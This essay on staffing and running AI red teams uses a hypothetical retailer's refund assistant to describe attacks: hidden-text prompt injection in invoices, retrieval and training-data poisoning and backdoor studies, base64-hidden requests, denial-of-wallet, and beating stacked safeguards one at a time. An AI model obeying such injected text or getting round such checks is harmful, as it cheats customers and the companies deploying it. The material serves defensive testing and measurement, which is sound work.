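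Knowing what a model can do also saves time. Larger models can often read base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, so an attacker can hide a forbidden request in it. A small model may not understand the encoding, and testing it that way would waste an afternoon. This knowledge dates quickly, though. Siva Kumar's team had specialised in attacking machine learning since 2018, but when it got access to GPT-4 in 2022, its tools, processes and list of known failures no longer worked, and it had to start again almost from scratch. So a recruit's familiarity with current models is probably more useful than an ability to derive gradients, provided she keeps it up to date.

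### How 22 practitioners understood the task

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or reuse datasets for red teaming language models. These datasets are collections of prompts or conversations meant to draw out harmful answers. The researchers found 107 suitable people through Hugging Face, where developers share models and data, and Papers with Code, which links research papers to software. They ranked them by how often others had downloaded, bookmarked or cited their work, and invited 76. Of the 22 who accepted, 15 were PhD students, three came from industry and one was still at school. All had a background in computer science.

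Twenty of them saw red teaming as a search. One pointed out that the search space is every possible combination of text, which nobody could cover, so the difficulty is deciding how to explore it. People with this view cared about attack success rate, how varied their prompts were, and how much of the space those prompts covered. The other two saw red teaming as classification. They decided in advance what counted as a failure, such as hate speech or a chatbot contradicting itself, and scored results against labelled examples.

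Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the search view to training in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. They attribute the other view to natural language processing, where sorting text into categories is a standard exercise. This doesn't fit their participants very well, because only four gave machine learning or reinforcement learning as their expertise, and three who named natural language processing still took the search view. The study had only two people on one side and nobody from outside computer science, so it can't show how much participants' training mattered.

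An employer may learn more from what the participants had in common. Nineteen studied single messages and replies rather than longer conversations. None had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science, although one remarked that only a professional could judge instructions for making poison gas. The same man, whose background was in machine learning, disliked rewriting prompts because "this kind of work does not contribute much in terms of technology". That attitude is reasonable in a researcher who has to publish new methods, but it would handicap a red teamer, because much of what attackers do is rewrite prompts.

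The study provides little evidence of how people from machine learning would do on a company's red team. Most of the interviewees were academics, and the researchers excluded datasets about security exploits, so the interviews can't show whether such people tend to overlook ordinary security flaws.

Some separate evidence suggests that how the task is described affects the results. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, adapted the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and gave them to an AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Instructions with examples did better and those that defined harm did worse, but the five originals also differed in other ways that might explain this. People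 may not respond as the AI attacker did, and a high success rate doesn't mean that the harms found were important. Still, the retailer could easily try two versions of its instructions on its own recruits.

### What a model builder has to learn

Searching for prompts that work doesn't show who would want to use them. Suppose an engineer spends two weeks computing a string that makes the retailer's assistant ignore its instructions. A thief might start by claiming for the same broken kettle from two accounts, and if the assistant pays both times, he has no use for the string. Engineers are used to measuring how a model performs across thousands of cases, but a thief needs only one that is profitable. Before testing anything, the engineer should write down who might attack the assistant, what they would gain and the easiest method she can think of. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly explain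 that attacks requiring a lot of effort are rare because most models are easy to jailbreak, so attackers seldom have a reason to do more.

The easiest way to attack an AI system may not involve the model. In another Microsoft operation, testers attacked an AI video service through an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common program for processing video. A specially made file could cause the service to send requests to internal systems that outsiders couldn't reach. The retailer's assistant similarly depends on a program that turns uploaded invoices into text. An engineer may think about that program only when the text comes out garbled, even though it regularly opens files from strangers. Academic habits encourage this blind spot, since researchers often study models in isolation, as Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*.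 Not everyone from machine learning has this blind spot, and the chip maker NVIDIA has credited data scientists with finding vulnerabilities.

Majumdar and colleagues add that most AI experts fail to consider insiders. An employee who can edit the retailer's returns policy does not need to trick the assistant, because it will retrieve the new wording and apply it.

Engineers also have to learn when to stop collecting data. If an engineer changes the customer number in a request and the assistant shows her a stranger's invoice, her instinct might be to run the test on ten thousand numbers to find out how often it works. But one invoice is enough to prove the flaw, and by collecting ten thousand she would cause a serious data breach. She may have the access to do this through her ordinary job, but that doesn't mean she has permission. Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI red teams adopt formal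 rules of engagement, the written limits that conventional red teams agree before they start. The retailer's rules might restrict her to test accounts and tell her to stop and report as soon as she sees a real customer's details.

The retailer can't give permission on behalf of other companies either. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues said OpenAI had cut off their lab's access to its models because the lab's red teaming produced harmful content. If the retailer's testers send the assistant's worst answers to an outside company's model for judging, that company could cut off their access too.

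Finally, the engineer has to describe what she found so that someone can fix it. Out of habit, she might report an attack success rate of 31 per cent on hidden text in invoices and conclude that the model is insufficiently robust. A developer wouldn't know what to change. Microsoft's team describes each case by naming the system, the kind of person the testers imitated, the steps they took, the weakness that made the attack possible and its impact. Following that pattern, she could explain that a dishonest seller can add a line of white text to an invoice, and that the assistant then rejected a valid claim in 31 of 100 attempts. The weakness is that the assistant can close a claim based on text in a document the seller wrote, and the impact is that honest customers lose their refunds.

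Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so she should ask the developers for more than an assistant that ignores hidden text. Sinha and colleagues advise designing systems that stay safe when the model fails. She could therefore recommend that the assistant check the order record before closing a claim, and pass the case to staff if the record and the invoice disagree. If she attaches the invoice and her exact messages, the developers can repeat the hundred attempts after the change.

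## What people from data work bring and lack

Suppose the retailer's developers reword the assistant's instructions to counter the hidden text in invoices, then repeat the hundred attempts. The attack now works 24 times, down from 31. This is weak evidence that the change helped, because even if the new wording had no effect, two sets of a hundred attempts would differ by seven or more about 30 per cent of the time. A data scientist would probably check this before anyone announced a fix.

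### Findings as estimates

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so a hundred tries of an attack are a sample of all the attempts attackers might make, and the success rate in that sample is only an estimate of the overall rate. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, makes the same point about all model evaluations and adds that researchers have mostly reported their results without a margin of error. In one public ranking, it found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were too small to distinguish from chance.

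Security testers seldom need this kind of reasoning because one demonstration is usually enough to prove a conventional flaw. Attacks that depend on two requests arriving at almost the same moment are one exception, but a penetration tester can have a long career without ever calculating a margin of error. Data scientists learn to calculate one early because they rarely have all the data they would like.

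They also learn to ask what a number measures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that a success rate means little unless the testers specify which attacks they sampled, what counted as success and what conditions applied. An earlier study reported that jailbreaks involving political activities succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against two OpenAI models. But of the ten political requests in its test set, only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules if answered, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Running the test more often would have made the 80 per cent figure more precise, but it would not have fixed the choice of requests.

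### Four successes in ten attempts

Suppose a tester uploads the doctored invoice ten times and the assistant wrongly closes the claim four times. The measured rate is 40 per cent. To find out which true rates are plausible, a data scientist can calculate a 95 per cent Wilson interval, which contains every true rate p that satisfies

|0.4 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/10)

The square root is the standard error, which is roughly how far a rate measured over ten attempts tends to fall from the true rate p. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, where 95 per cent of results lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. Solving for p gives a range of about 17 to 69 per cent. At the lower end, the standard error is 0.119, and 1.96 × 0.119 ≈ 0.23, the distance from 0.17 to the measured rate of 0.40. Ranges calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 per cent of the time.

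Most textbooks start with a simpler formula, which calculates the standard error from the measured rate instead of from p. It fails badly when an attack never works in the sample. After no successes in ten attempts, it gives a range of 0 to 0 per cent, which implies that the attack is impossible. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to 28 per cent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the simple formula's 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals or a Bayesian alternative for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items.

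The tester's report should therefore state that the attack worked in 4 of 10 attempts, with a plausible range of 17 to 69 per cent. That is precise enough for the retailer's first decision, because even at 17 per cent a dishonest seller could cheat many customers. The range is too wide to judge a fix, though. If the attack works in 3 of 10 attempts afterwards, nobody can tell whether the fix made a difference. With 40 successes in 100 attempts, the range would narrow to 31 to 50 per cent, so the extra 90 attempts are worth making once there is a fix to evaluate.

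### An attack that works once in a hundred tries

Another attack might persuade the assistant to refund a stranger's order, but only 1 per cent of the time. The chance of seeing no success in 100 attempts is 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, so more than a third of testers who tried it 100 times would conclude that it doesn't work. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, a tester needs n attempts, where 0.99^n ≤ 0.05. This gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so the tester needs 299 attempts.

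After a hundred failures, then, she should report the number of attempts and the highest success rate they could easily have missed, which is about 3 per cent (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), rather than say that the assistant resists the attack. The retailer might accept that rate for rude answers, but it shouldn't for refunds, because a thief can also try a hundred times, and an attack with a 1 per cent success rate would then have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one refund. Limiting each account to 20 requests a day would cut the daily chance to 18 per cent per account.

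Researchers can make an attack look stronger by giving it many tries at each request without saying so clearly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes a study in which a new jailbreaking method scored 89 per cent and an established one scored 31 per cent. The new method had generated 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising, while the established one had generated only one. When the paper's researchers sent 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak, 83 per cent succeeded at least once. The retailer's testers should report the success rate per attempt and, separately, the chance of at least one success in a stated number of tries.

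### When attempts are not independent

All these calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. These assumptions can fail in ordinary ways. If the retailer's software saves answers and reuses them for identical questions, a hundred identical attempts amount to one. If the tester continues in the same chat, the model's earlier refusals are part of its input, and it may repeat them. The developers may also change the assistant during the test.

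Repeating the same few prompts causes a less obvious problem, which is that the result can look more precise than it is. Suppose the tester writes ten versions of the hidden line and runs each one ten times. Four versions work every time and six never work. She has 40 successes in 100 attempts, which seems to justify the range of 31 to 50 per cent. But she has learned almost nothing from the repeats about how other versions would do. To estimate that, she has only four successes in ten, and the range is 17 to 69 per cent again. In real results, repeats usually add some information, but less than the same number of new versions would. In simulations of grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that even the standard correction for grouping gave unreliable intervals when samples were small.

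A tester can make the same mistake with the 299 attempts. If one invoice layout in a hundred always fools the assistant, the average rate across layouts is 1 per cent. A tester who picks a layout at random and uploads it 299 times has a 99 per cent chance of seeing nothing. She is much more likely to find the problem if she tries 299 different layouts once each. Data from public contests need similar care, since one contestant may make hundreds of nearly identical attempts.

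### A judge that makes mistakes

An automated judge adds errors of its own. Suppose an attack truly works 2 per cent of the time. The judge catches 90 per cent of the successes, but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the failures. On average, 1,000 attempts would give these results:

| | Judge flags a success | Judge flags nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack worked | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Attack failed | 49 | 931 | 980 |
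| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The measured rate is 6.7 per cent, more than three times the true rate. The judge is right about 95 per cent of the time, but most of the replies it flags are false alarms because failed attacks far outnumber successful ones.

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can undo the damage. The measured rate equals 0.90 × true rate + 0.05 × (1 − true rate), and rearranging this gives

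true rate = (measured rate − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.02

The correction dates from 1978, and researchers have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automated judges and shows how to calculate a range around the result. The tester has to estimate the judge's error rates by labelling some replies herself, which adds uncertainty. If she labelled 100 successes and 200 failures and found exactly the error rates above, the paper's formula would give a range of 0 to about 6 per cent around the corrected 2 per cent. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 200 labelled failures, so labelling more failures would narrow the range more than running more attacks would.

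In her report to the retailer, the tester should replace the 6.7 per cent with the corrected rate and its range. With only 67 flagged replies, she can also read them all, discard the false alarms and attach the real successes as evidence. She should then check a sample of the other 933 for successes the judge missed.

A judge's errors may also change when the assistant does. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which two systems have the same true rate of 50 per cent and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent. After a fix, the retailer's assistant might start pointing out that an invoice describes a claim as settled although the order record disagrees. A judge that looks for the word "settled" would count this as a successful attack, and the fix would seem to have made things worse. The tester therefore needs to measure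 the judge's errors before and after the change.

### Where the records came from

Data engineers know how records reach the model. If an assistant starts refunding anyone who types "as agreed with Martin", a tester can show that the phrase works, but a data engineer can find out how it got into the data. She would look for the first weekly batch of chats that contained the phrase, the job that loaded the batch and the accounts that wrote the chats. If 250 of those chats came from six accounts opened on the same afternoon, she has probably found the attack.

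She can do this only if the pipeline keeps a history. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI, CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends logging how data moves through an AI system. Changes should go into a ledger that people can add to but not rewrite, and whoever revises a dataset should digitally sign the new version. A red teamer from data engineering could test these controls by using a contractor's account to change one label, then checking whether anyone could tell who had done it. But a signature shows only who submitted a record and that nobody has altered it since, so a false chat from a dishonest customer would pass.

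Private records enter training data by the same route. Customers type addresses and card numbers into chats, and support staff paste in notes about them. The NSA recommends masking, which replaces such details with realistic fakes. A data engineer will have a good idea where masking fails. It may cover the address field but miss an address in the middle of a sentence, or it may run after a nightly job has copied the originals to a test server. To check, she could add a made-up customer with a unique address to a copy of the chats, then search for that address at each later stage of the pipeline.

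### Who may write to the retrieval store

A false document in the retrieval store can affect answers as soon as the software indexes it, whereas a false chat has no effect until the next retraining. Retrieval software typically converts the customer's question and every document into lists of numbers, then gives the model the few documents whose lists are closest to the question's. An attacker's document must resemble the question closely enough to be among those few, and it must also steer the answer. According to *TRIS* (2026), this requires access only to the document collection, and in earlier work five planted documents per question succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. A large collection may offer little protection, since the model reads only the closest matches. According to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the planted text can also keep working across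 many customers' sessions.

Company data stores are usually safer than the open web because their owners know the sources in advance and few people can write to them, as *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) notes. But more people may contribute to the text than the owner realises. At the retailer, the policy team edits the returns policy, while nightly jobs might load product descriptions from marketplace sellers and reviews from customers. A seller could add a line to a kettle's description claiming that kettles are exempt from refunds. A data engineer can list every account and job that writes to the store and work out who controls the text each one adds.

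She can also check which users can read which documents. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* warns that when several groups share a vector database, one group's documents may appear in answers to another. If the retailer offers the same assistant to its sellers, one seller might see another's wholesale prices. OWASP recommends enforcing permissions within the database, checking documents for hidden text before adding them and logging what the software retrieves.

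### How little poison it takes

Data engineers often judge bad records by their share of the total, which can lead them to underestimate attacks that need only a few hundred documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

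Souly and colleagues also gave existing models further training, which is closer to what the retailer does each week, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. The experiments are limited because gibberish is easy to notice and, in a related test, more training on clean text gradually weakened the attack. But an engineer would still be wrong to dismiss a few hundred strange chats just because they are only half a per cent of the week's total.

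Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a more dangerous effect. They poisoned the web text used to train models of up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. In one version of the attack, the largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for about 93 per cent of prompts containing the trigger, compared with about 10 per cent in another version. Poisoned and clean models scored almost the same on ordinary ability tests.

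A data scientist should notice that the 93 per cent is an at-least-once count. She should also notice that the dose was 0.1 per cent of the training text, or about 100 million tokens, while the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues still found some effect at much lower doses.

An outside attacker also has to get the poison past the developer's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often comments planted on public websites would get through. Comments appeared on 3.4 per cent of pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In a simulation, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those survived filtering. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13 per cent of pages. By comparison, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 per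 cent of the documents in one large open training set. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites and tested a single set of filters, so the figure could be quite different for other developers. They suggest that developers treat pages where anyone can post as riskier, and a data engineer could apply the same rule to the retailer's product reviews.

Some website owners use tools that waste AI crawlers' time or feed them false material. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 564 documents produced by such tools in Common Crawl and one in FineWeb, a public training set. They also found errors in about two thirds of the computer code samples they examined from one tool. Yet 93.6 per cent of the samples passed a standard filter, which checked the code's format but not whether it was correct, compared with 95.0 per cent of genuine code.

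### An attacker is not noise

Many of the checks that data people write are weak against attackers because they are designed to catch accidents. Scanners misread digits and customers mistype dates, but over thousands of records these errors partly cancel out, so data scientists learn to remove the oddest records and trust the rest. An attacker's records all skew the results in the same direction, and the attacker can make them look tidier than an honest customer's angry, misspelt complaint.

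Suppose 250 of the retailer's 50,000 weekly chats are fake. A random sample of 500 would contain two or three of them on average, with only about an 8 per cent chance of missing them all, but each would look like a polite customer getting a refund. The engineer would do better to ask what an attacker might want the model to learn, and then search for refunds that no order record supports. Similarly, if a day's logs disappear, she will suspect a failed job, but she also has to consider that somebody may have deleted them.

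Averages can mislead in security. If a tester tries 40 wordings of the hidden line and one works 80 per cent of the time while the rest never work, the average success rate is 2 per cent. A dishonest seller will use the one that works, so the report should lead with it. A data scientist's caution is still useful, because the highest of 40 measured rates may be high largely by chance. If every wording had a true rate of 2 per cent and she tried each one 20 times, there would be a more than 90 per cent chance that at least one would score 10 per cent or higher. She should test the most successful wording again before reporting its rate.

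People from data work probably most lack knowledge of web applications, networks and identity systems, which control who can log in and what each account may do. A data scientist often works on a table that somebody else exported, and may never have looked at the requests that produced it. She could start with measured testing, but would need to learn some web security before testing the application herself.

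Data engineers are closer to this work because they already manage access to databases, but they may see permissions mainly as something that stops a job from running. Suppose the nightly job that copies invoices uses an account that can read every customer's records, and an engineer gave an AI assistant the same account to save time. A data engineer new to red teaming would know what the account can read, but would still have to learn to ask what a stranger could do with it through the assistant's chat window.

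## What people from site reliability work bring and lack

Site reliability engineers already look after most of what red teamers target when they test pipelines and infrastructure, including the servers, accounts and networks that a model runs on. They also spend much of their time working out how a system could fail, though they usually deal with accidental failures rather than attacks.

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of what reliability and security work share. About a hundred people at Google contributed to it. Heather Adkins, who leads Google's Office of Cybersecurity Resilience, says each chapter paired an expert on reliability with an expert on security (*The One With Heather Adkins*, Google podcast, recorded November 2025). The book is about building and defending systems, so its lessons for red teamers are mostly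 indirect.

### Practices with a counterpart in security

A reliability engineer at the retailer probably has a diagram of which services depend on which others. The assistant depends on the program that reads invoices, the retrieval store, the order database and the payment system. *Disaster Planning*, a chapter of the Google book by Robinson, Noonan and colleagues, recommends starting a plan by identifying the most critical operations and everything they depend on.

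A red teamer can use the same diagram, but she has to read it differently. The reliability engineer asks what would stop working if the payment system went down, while the red teamer asks what she could make the payment system do if she controlled the assistant. A component can matter little for the first question and a lot for the second. For example, customers wouldn't notice if the tool that copies new software to the servers broke for an afternoon, so it may get little attention in a plan for outages. But anyone who controls that tool can replace the software on every server.

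Reliability engineers also need to adjust their monitoring. They track how many requests arrive, how quickly the service answers and how many requests end in errors. A refund obtained through prompt injection produces no error, so it appears as a success on all their charts. The engineers would have to add more direct measures of harm, such as the number of refunds without a supporting order record, then run a harmless version of the attack to check that it triggers an alert.

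Planned failure exercises are probably the closest reliability engineers come to red teaming. According to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, Google's reliability engineers started the company's Disaster Recovery Testing programme in 2006 to cause failures deliberately and expose risks that nobody had accounted for. *Weathering the Unexpected* describes it as an annual, company-wide exercise that lasts several days. People who run such exercises learn to limit the damage and undo their changes, and pipeline testing requires both.

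Some of these exercises target parts of a system at random. O'Reilly's *Building and Delivering* describes a tool called kube-monkey that deletes running parts of a cluster this way, and points out that attackers exploit how a system really behaves rather than how its designers documented it. An attacker would choose what to break, so a security version of the exercise might block the retailer's fraud check just as a false claim arrives, to find out whether the assistant pays the claim anyway.

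People from site reliability work can apply incident command to red teaming with little change. Google's *Incident Management Guide* traces the company's system to an American standard for emergencies such as wildfires. An incident commander coordinates the response, an operations lead runs the technical work and a communications lead keeps everyone else informed. Google uses this system for both outages and security incidents. A red team should be similarly clear about who can stop an exercise, so that testers don't have to debate it if a real customer's refund disappears during a test.

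Reviews that don't assign blame also suit red teaming. If testers find that a contractor's account can overwrite the stored model, they could name the manager who granted the permission, and she would remove it. But if they ask why the retailer gives such broad access for a narrow job, they may find another twenty accounts with the same problem. Adkins found that measures against malicious employees often match those against honest mistakes. A wrong number in a configuration file can take down a website whether someone typed it by accident or on purpose, and having a second person review the change guards against both. Reviewers still have to consider that someone meant harm, which may feel unnatural to people from site reliability work, who normally assume that everyone meant well.

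### When staying up makes a system less secure

*Reliability, Security, and AI risk*, a reader's notes on the first chapter of the Google book, quotes the book's example of an electronic door lock. If the power fails, a lock designed for safety opens so people can get out. A burglar could get past that lock by cutting the power, so a lock designed for security stays shut.

Software designers face the same choice. Google's chapter on resilience describes a service that can't load its list of who may do what. The service can stay available by letting everyone in or stay secure by letting nobody in. Suppose the retailer's assistant sends each claim to a fraud-checking service and gets no reply within two seconds. A reliability engineer might let small refunds through so honest customers don't have to wait. A thief could then flood the fraud check with requests and submit false claims while it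 is too busy to respond.

Backup systems create a similar opening, because attackers can push a system towards its less secure option. The retailer might switch to an older, smaller model whenever the main one is overloaded. If the older model is easier to jailbreak, an attacker has a reason to cause the overload. A reliability engineer will know exactly when the switch happens, so a red team should ask her.

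The two fields also differ on openness. At Google, everyone can use the tool that tracks outages, which helps colleagues find out what is wrong. But before announcing a security incident, Adkins has to consider whether the attacker is reading.

### The parts around the model

Reliability engineers can test much of an AI deployment with knowledge they already have. A model server is a machine that loads the model's weights and answers requests from other software. In normal use, the retailer's website checks who the customer is and filters the message before passing it to the model server. Anyone who can contact the server directly may avoid both steps. A reliability engineer knows how to list the machines that can reach the server and would notice any that shouldn't have access, such as an office printer.

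The software on these servers often runs in containers, which package a program with the files it needs and separate it from other programs on the same machine. If the assistant can write and run small programs, such as one that adds up the lines of an invoice, its container must confine any program an attacker persuades the assistant to run. A tester should check which files the container shares with the machine it runs on and which networks it can reach. A shared folder full of passwords would be a serious finding. SANS includes escapes from containers in its course on attacking AI systems, but the retailer may not need anything so advanced.

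Services also need credentials to identify themselves to one another. Google warns that an attacker who takes over one program can use everything available to the account it runs under, including data meant for other programs. If the assistant uses one account to look up orders and issue refunds, the retailer could create a separate account for refunds and let only a small refund program use it. Changing credentials regularly also helps, because a thief must come back for the new ones and may get caught. But a reliability engineer knows that a service can stop if its old credential expires before the new one arrives.

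An engineer who sees logs as a tool for finding faults may let the whole department read them, or delete them too soon. Chat logs may contain customers' addresses and the assistant's standing instructions, and SANS warns that exposed monitoring dashboards can reveal full prompt histories. Robinson and colleagues put the industry average for detecting an intrusion at about 200 days, so a retailer that keeps its logs for 30 days might have nothing left from the start of an attack.

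Rate limits restrict how many requests a user can make in a given time. Reliability engineers use them to keep servers from being overloaded, so they may choose a limit based on what the servers can handle. But even a strict limit of 20 requests a day per account lets an attacker with 50 accounts make 1,000 attempts a day. An attack that works only 1 per cent of the time is then almost certain to succeed at least once. The tester should therefore find out how easily one person can open 50 accounts.

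Requests to a language model also vary widely in cost, since longer inputs and answers take more computing. In a denial-of-wallet attack, an attacker runs up the owner's bill. Suppose a normal request costs the retailer a penny, but a very long invoice with a request for a comment on every line costs 30 pence. Twenty accounts each making 60 of these long requests an hour would cost £360 an hour, or more than £22,000 between six on Friday evening and eight on Monday morning. The service might stay fast and free of errors throughout.

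A reliability engineer might respond with a daily spending cap of £1,000, but the attacker could use it up in under three hours and shut the assistant down for everybody. A cap on each account would be better, as long as attackers can't easily create more accounts.

### Tools that don't ask for a password

Data scientists often install tools for their own use that later become part of a company's infrastructure. NVIDIA's introduction to its AI red team gives three examples. MLflow, which records training runs and stores models, has no authentication by default. TensorBoard, which displays charts of a model's training, has none at all. Jupyter lets people write and run code in a web browser, and people often start it with authentication turned off. Anyone who can reach an open Jupyter server can probably run code on the machine.

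NVIDIA asks teams to know that TensorBoard has no authentication and to restrict network access accordingly, but doesn't argue that authentication should be added. A reliability engineer can easily restrict access once she knows the tool is there. If a data scientist started it one afternoon to look at a chart, she may not know.

An attacker can also take over the host of an open MLflow server through deserialisation, which turns a stored file back into working objects. Some model files use Python's pickle format, which can run code during this step. NVIDIA suggests blocking pickle files outside development and converting models for live services to a safer format such as ONNX. The retailer's reliability engineers may already require approval for every new program on a live server but let model files through because they look like data. A red teamer from this background could test whether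 a file from an ordinary employee's account would get onto a server without approval.

Software defaults change, so NVIDIA's examples may not hold for every current version. SANS's new course teaches attacks on exposed MLflow servers and on exposed hosts running Ollama, a program for serving models. This suggests testers still come across them, but it doesn't show how common they are or what today's defaults are. The retailer can check its own tools by starting each one in a test environment with the team's usual command, then trying to open it from another machine without logging in.

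### A model server starts scanning the network

NVIDIA also lists short scenarios for tabletop exercises, in which a team talks through an imaginary incident. In one, somebody is scanning the internal network from an inference server (also called a model server) that hosts a language model. Scanning means trying many addresses to find which machines respond and what they run, often to choose the next target.

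Suppose the retailer's on-call engineer gets an alert at 2:10 a.m. A model server that normally contacts four other services has tried 3,000 internal addresses in ten minutes. She checks for an innocent explanation, such as a colleague's planned inventory or a faulty monitoring program, and finds none. The other servers can carry the night's traffic, so she would probably take this one out of service, replace it with a fresh copy and investigate in the morning.

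Replacing a faulty server is sensible. Google's chapter on crisis management explains that reliability engineers usually fix first and document later, because a broken system "won't resist being fixed". If there is an intruder, though, replacing the server may destroy the evidence in its memory. The new copy may have the same weakness, and any credentials the intruder has stolen will still work. The intruder may also realise that somebody has noticed, and either go quiet or do as much damage as possible before leaving.

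A security team would therefore investigate before repairing anything. Someone would declare an incident and take command. The responders would avoid company email, since the intruder might be reading it. They wouldn't log in to the server, because that could expose an administrator's credentials, but they could copy its disk remotely, which Google Cloud describes as almost instantaneous on cloud systems. They would also collect network logs, list every credential the server held and look for similar scans from other machines. They would cut off access everywhere at once, but only after working out how far the intruder had got.

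Google makes an exception for imminent and clearly identifiable danger. If the server holds a credential that can issue refunds, the retailer may have to revoke it immediately, even though this alerts the intruder. Google says executives usually make these decisions, with advice from the incident commander.

A red teamer would also want to know why the assistant's server was scanning the network. An intruder may have got in through an open management page or a harmful model file. But if the assistant can run code, a customer may have asked it to scan the network, or hidden the request in an invoice, without anyone breaking into the server. The evidence would then be in the chat logs from about two o'clock, where a reliability engineer might not think to look. Replacing the server with a fresh copy would not fix the problem, because the same message would start another scan.

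NVIDIA suggests asking who is responsible for the models and whether that person would know if somebody had changed them. The retailer could compare the stored model with a record of the approved version. The red teamer might also ask what the scan was meant to find and whether the monitoring would have caught a slower one. With permission, the team could test the monitoring by scanning a copy of the system at one address a minute. The reliability engineer is well suited to run that test because she knows which traffic is normal and how to stop the scan if something breaks.

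### Three replicas of one model

Reliability engineers often protect a service by running several copies, called replicas. Suppose the retailer runs three model servers, and each is out of action 1 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three are down together with a probability of

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. A load balancer, which distributes requests among the servers, can nearly always find one that works.

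Suppose an attacker finds a line of text that makes the model approve a false refund. All three servers run the same model, so if the text works 40 per cent of the time on one server, it works equally often on the others. The load balancer sends each request to only one server, so adding replicas gives the retailer no protection against this attack.

Experienced reliability engineers know that failures are not always independent. If three servers each fail one time in a hundred, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together about once in a million. If a tenth of each server's failures come from a shared cause, such as a bad software update, all three will fail together about once in a thousand. Adkins and colleagues describe a Google password manager that received a sudden rush of traffic in 2012. Its main replica stopped responding, the load balancer sent the traffic to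 the second replica, and that failed the same way. Bellovin (2010) gives an older example from the telephone network, in which two calls arriving within a hundredth of a second of each other crashed a processor, and would crash the backup if they reached it the same way.

Both were accidents, and engineers can estimate how often accidents will happen. Past frequency can be badly misleading when there is an attacker. A phrase that fools the assistant might occur in one ordinary request in a million. At 100,000 requests a day, the retailer would see it about once every ten days, and an engineer might reasonably put off fixing it. But an attacker who discovers the phrase can send it 500 times in an hour.

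Backups can fail for the same reason. The notes on the Google book mention Code Spaces, a company that stored other people's software. In 2014, an attacker took over its administrative tools and deleted all its data, including every backup, and the company was out of business within hours. The backups might have survived any number of disk failures, but the attacker could delete them all with one set of tools.

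Using different models would help only if they had different weaknesses. Bellovin points out that programmers who write separate versions of the same software often make the same mistakes. Language models trained on similar text may also share weaknesses, so the retailer would have to test whether an attack that works on one also works on the other.

The same mistake can make a series of safeguards look stronger than it is. Suppose a filter, the assistant itself and a second model that reviews refunds each stop 99 per cent of attacks in testing. Multiplying the three failure rates again gives one in a million. But if the attacker can tell which safeguard stopped him, he can defeat them one at a time. He tries about 100 wordings to get past the filter, keeps the one that worked, and varies the rest of the message until it gets past the assistant and then the reviewer. If the tricks don't interfere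 with one another, he needs about 300 attempts on average instead of a million. SANS teaches students to identify which safeguard blocked them. The retailer could use the same refusal message for every safeguard, although differences in response time might still reveal which one blocked the attack. It would do better to add a safeguard that doesn't read the attacker's text, such as a rule in the payment system that limits each refund to the price of the order.

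People who maintain systems can also assume too readily that whatever they find belongs there. During one exercise, Google's red team put a wireless device on a rack in a data centre and plugged it into the internal network. When the testers came back to remove it, a technician had neatly tied up its cables.

### What job advertisements suggest

There is little direct evidence of how reliability engineers perform as AI red teamers. Most of the case for recruiting them rests on the similarity between the two kinds of work. Job advertisements show that employers value reliability experience, but not necessarily as a route into AI red teaming.

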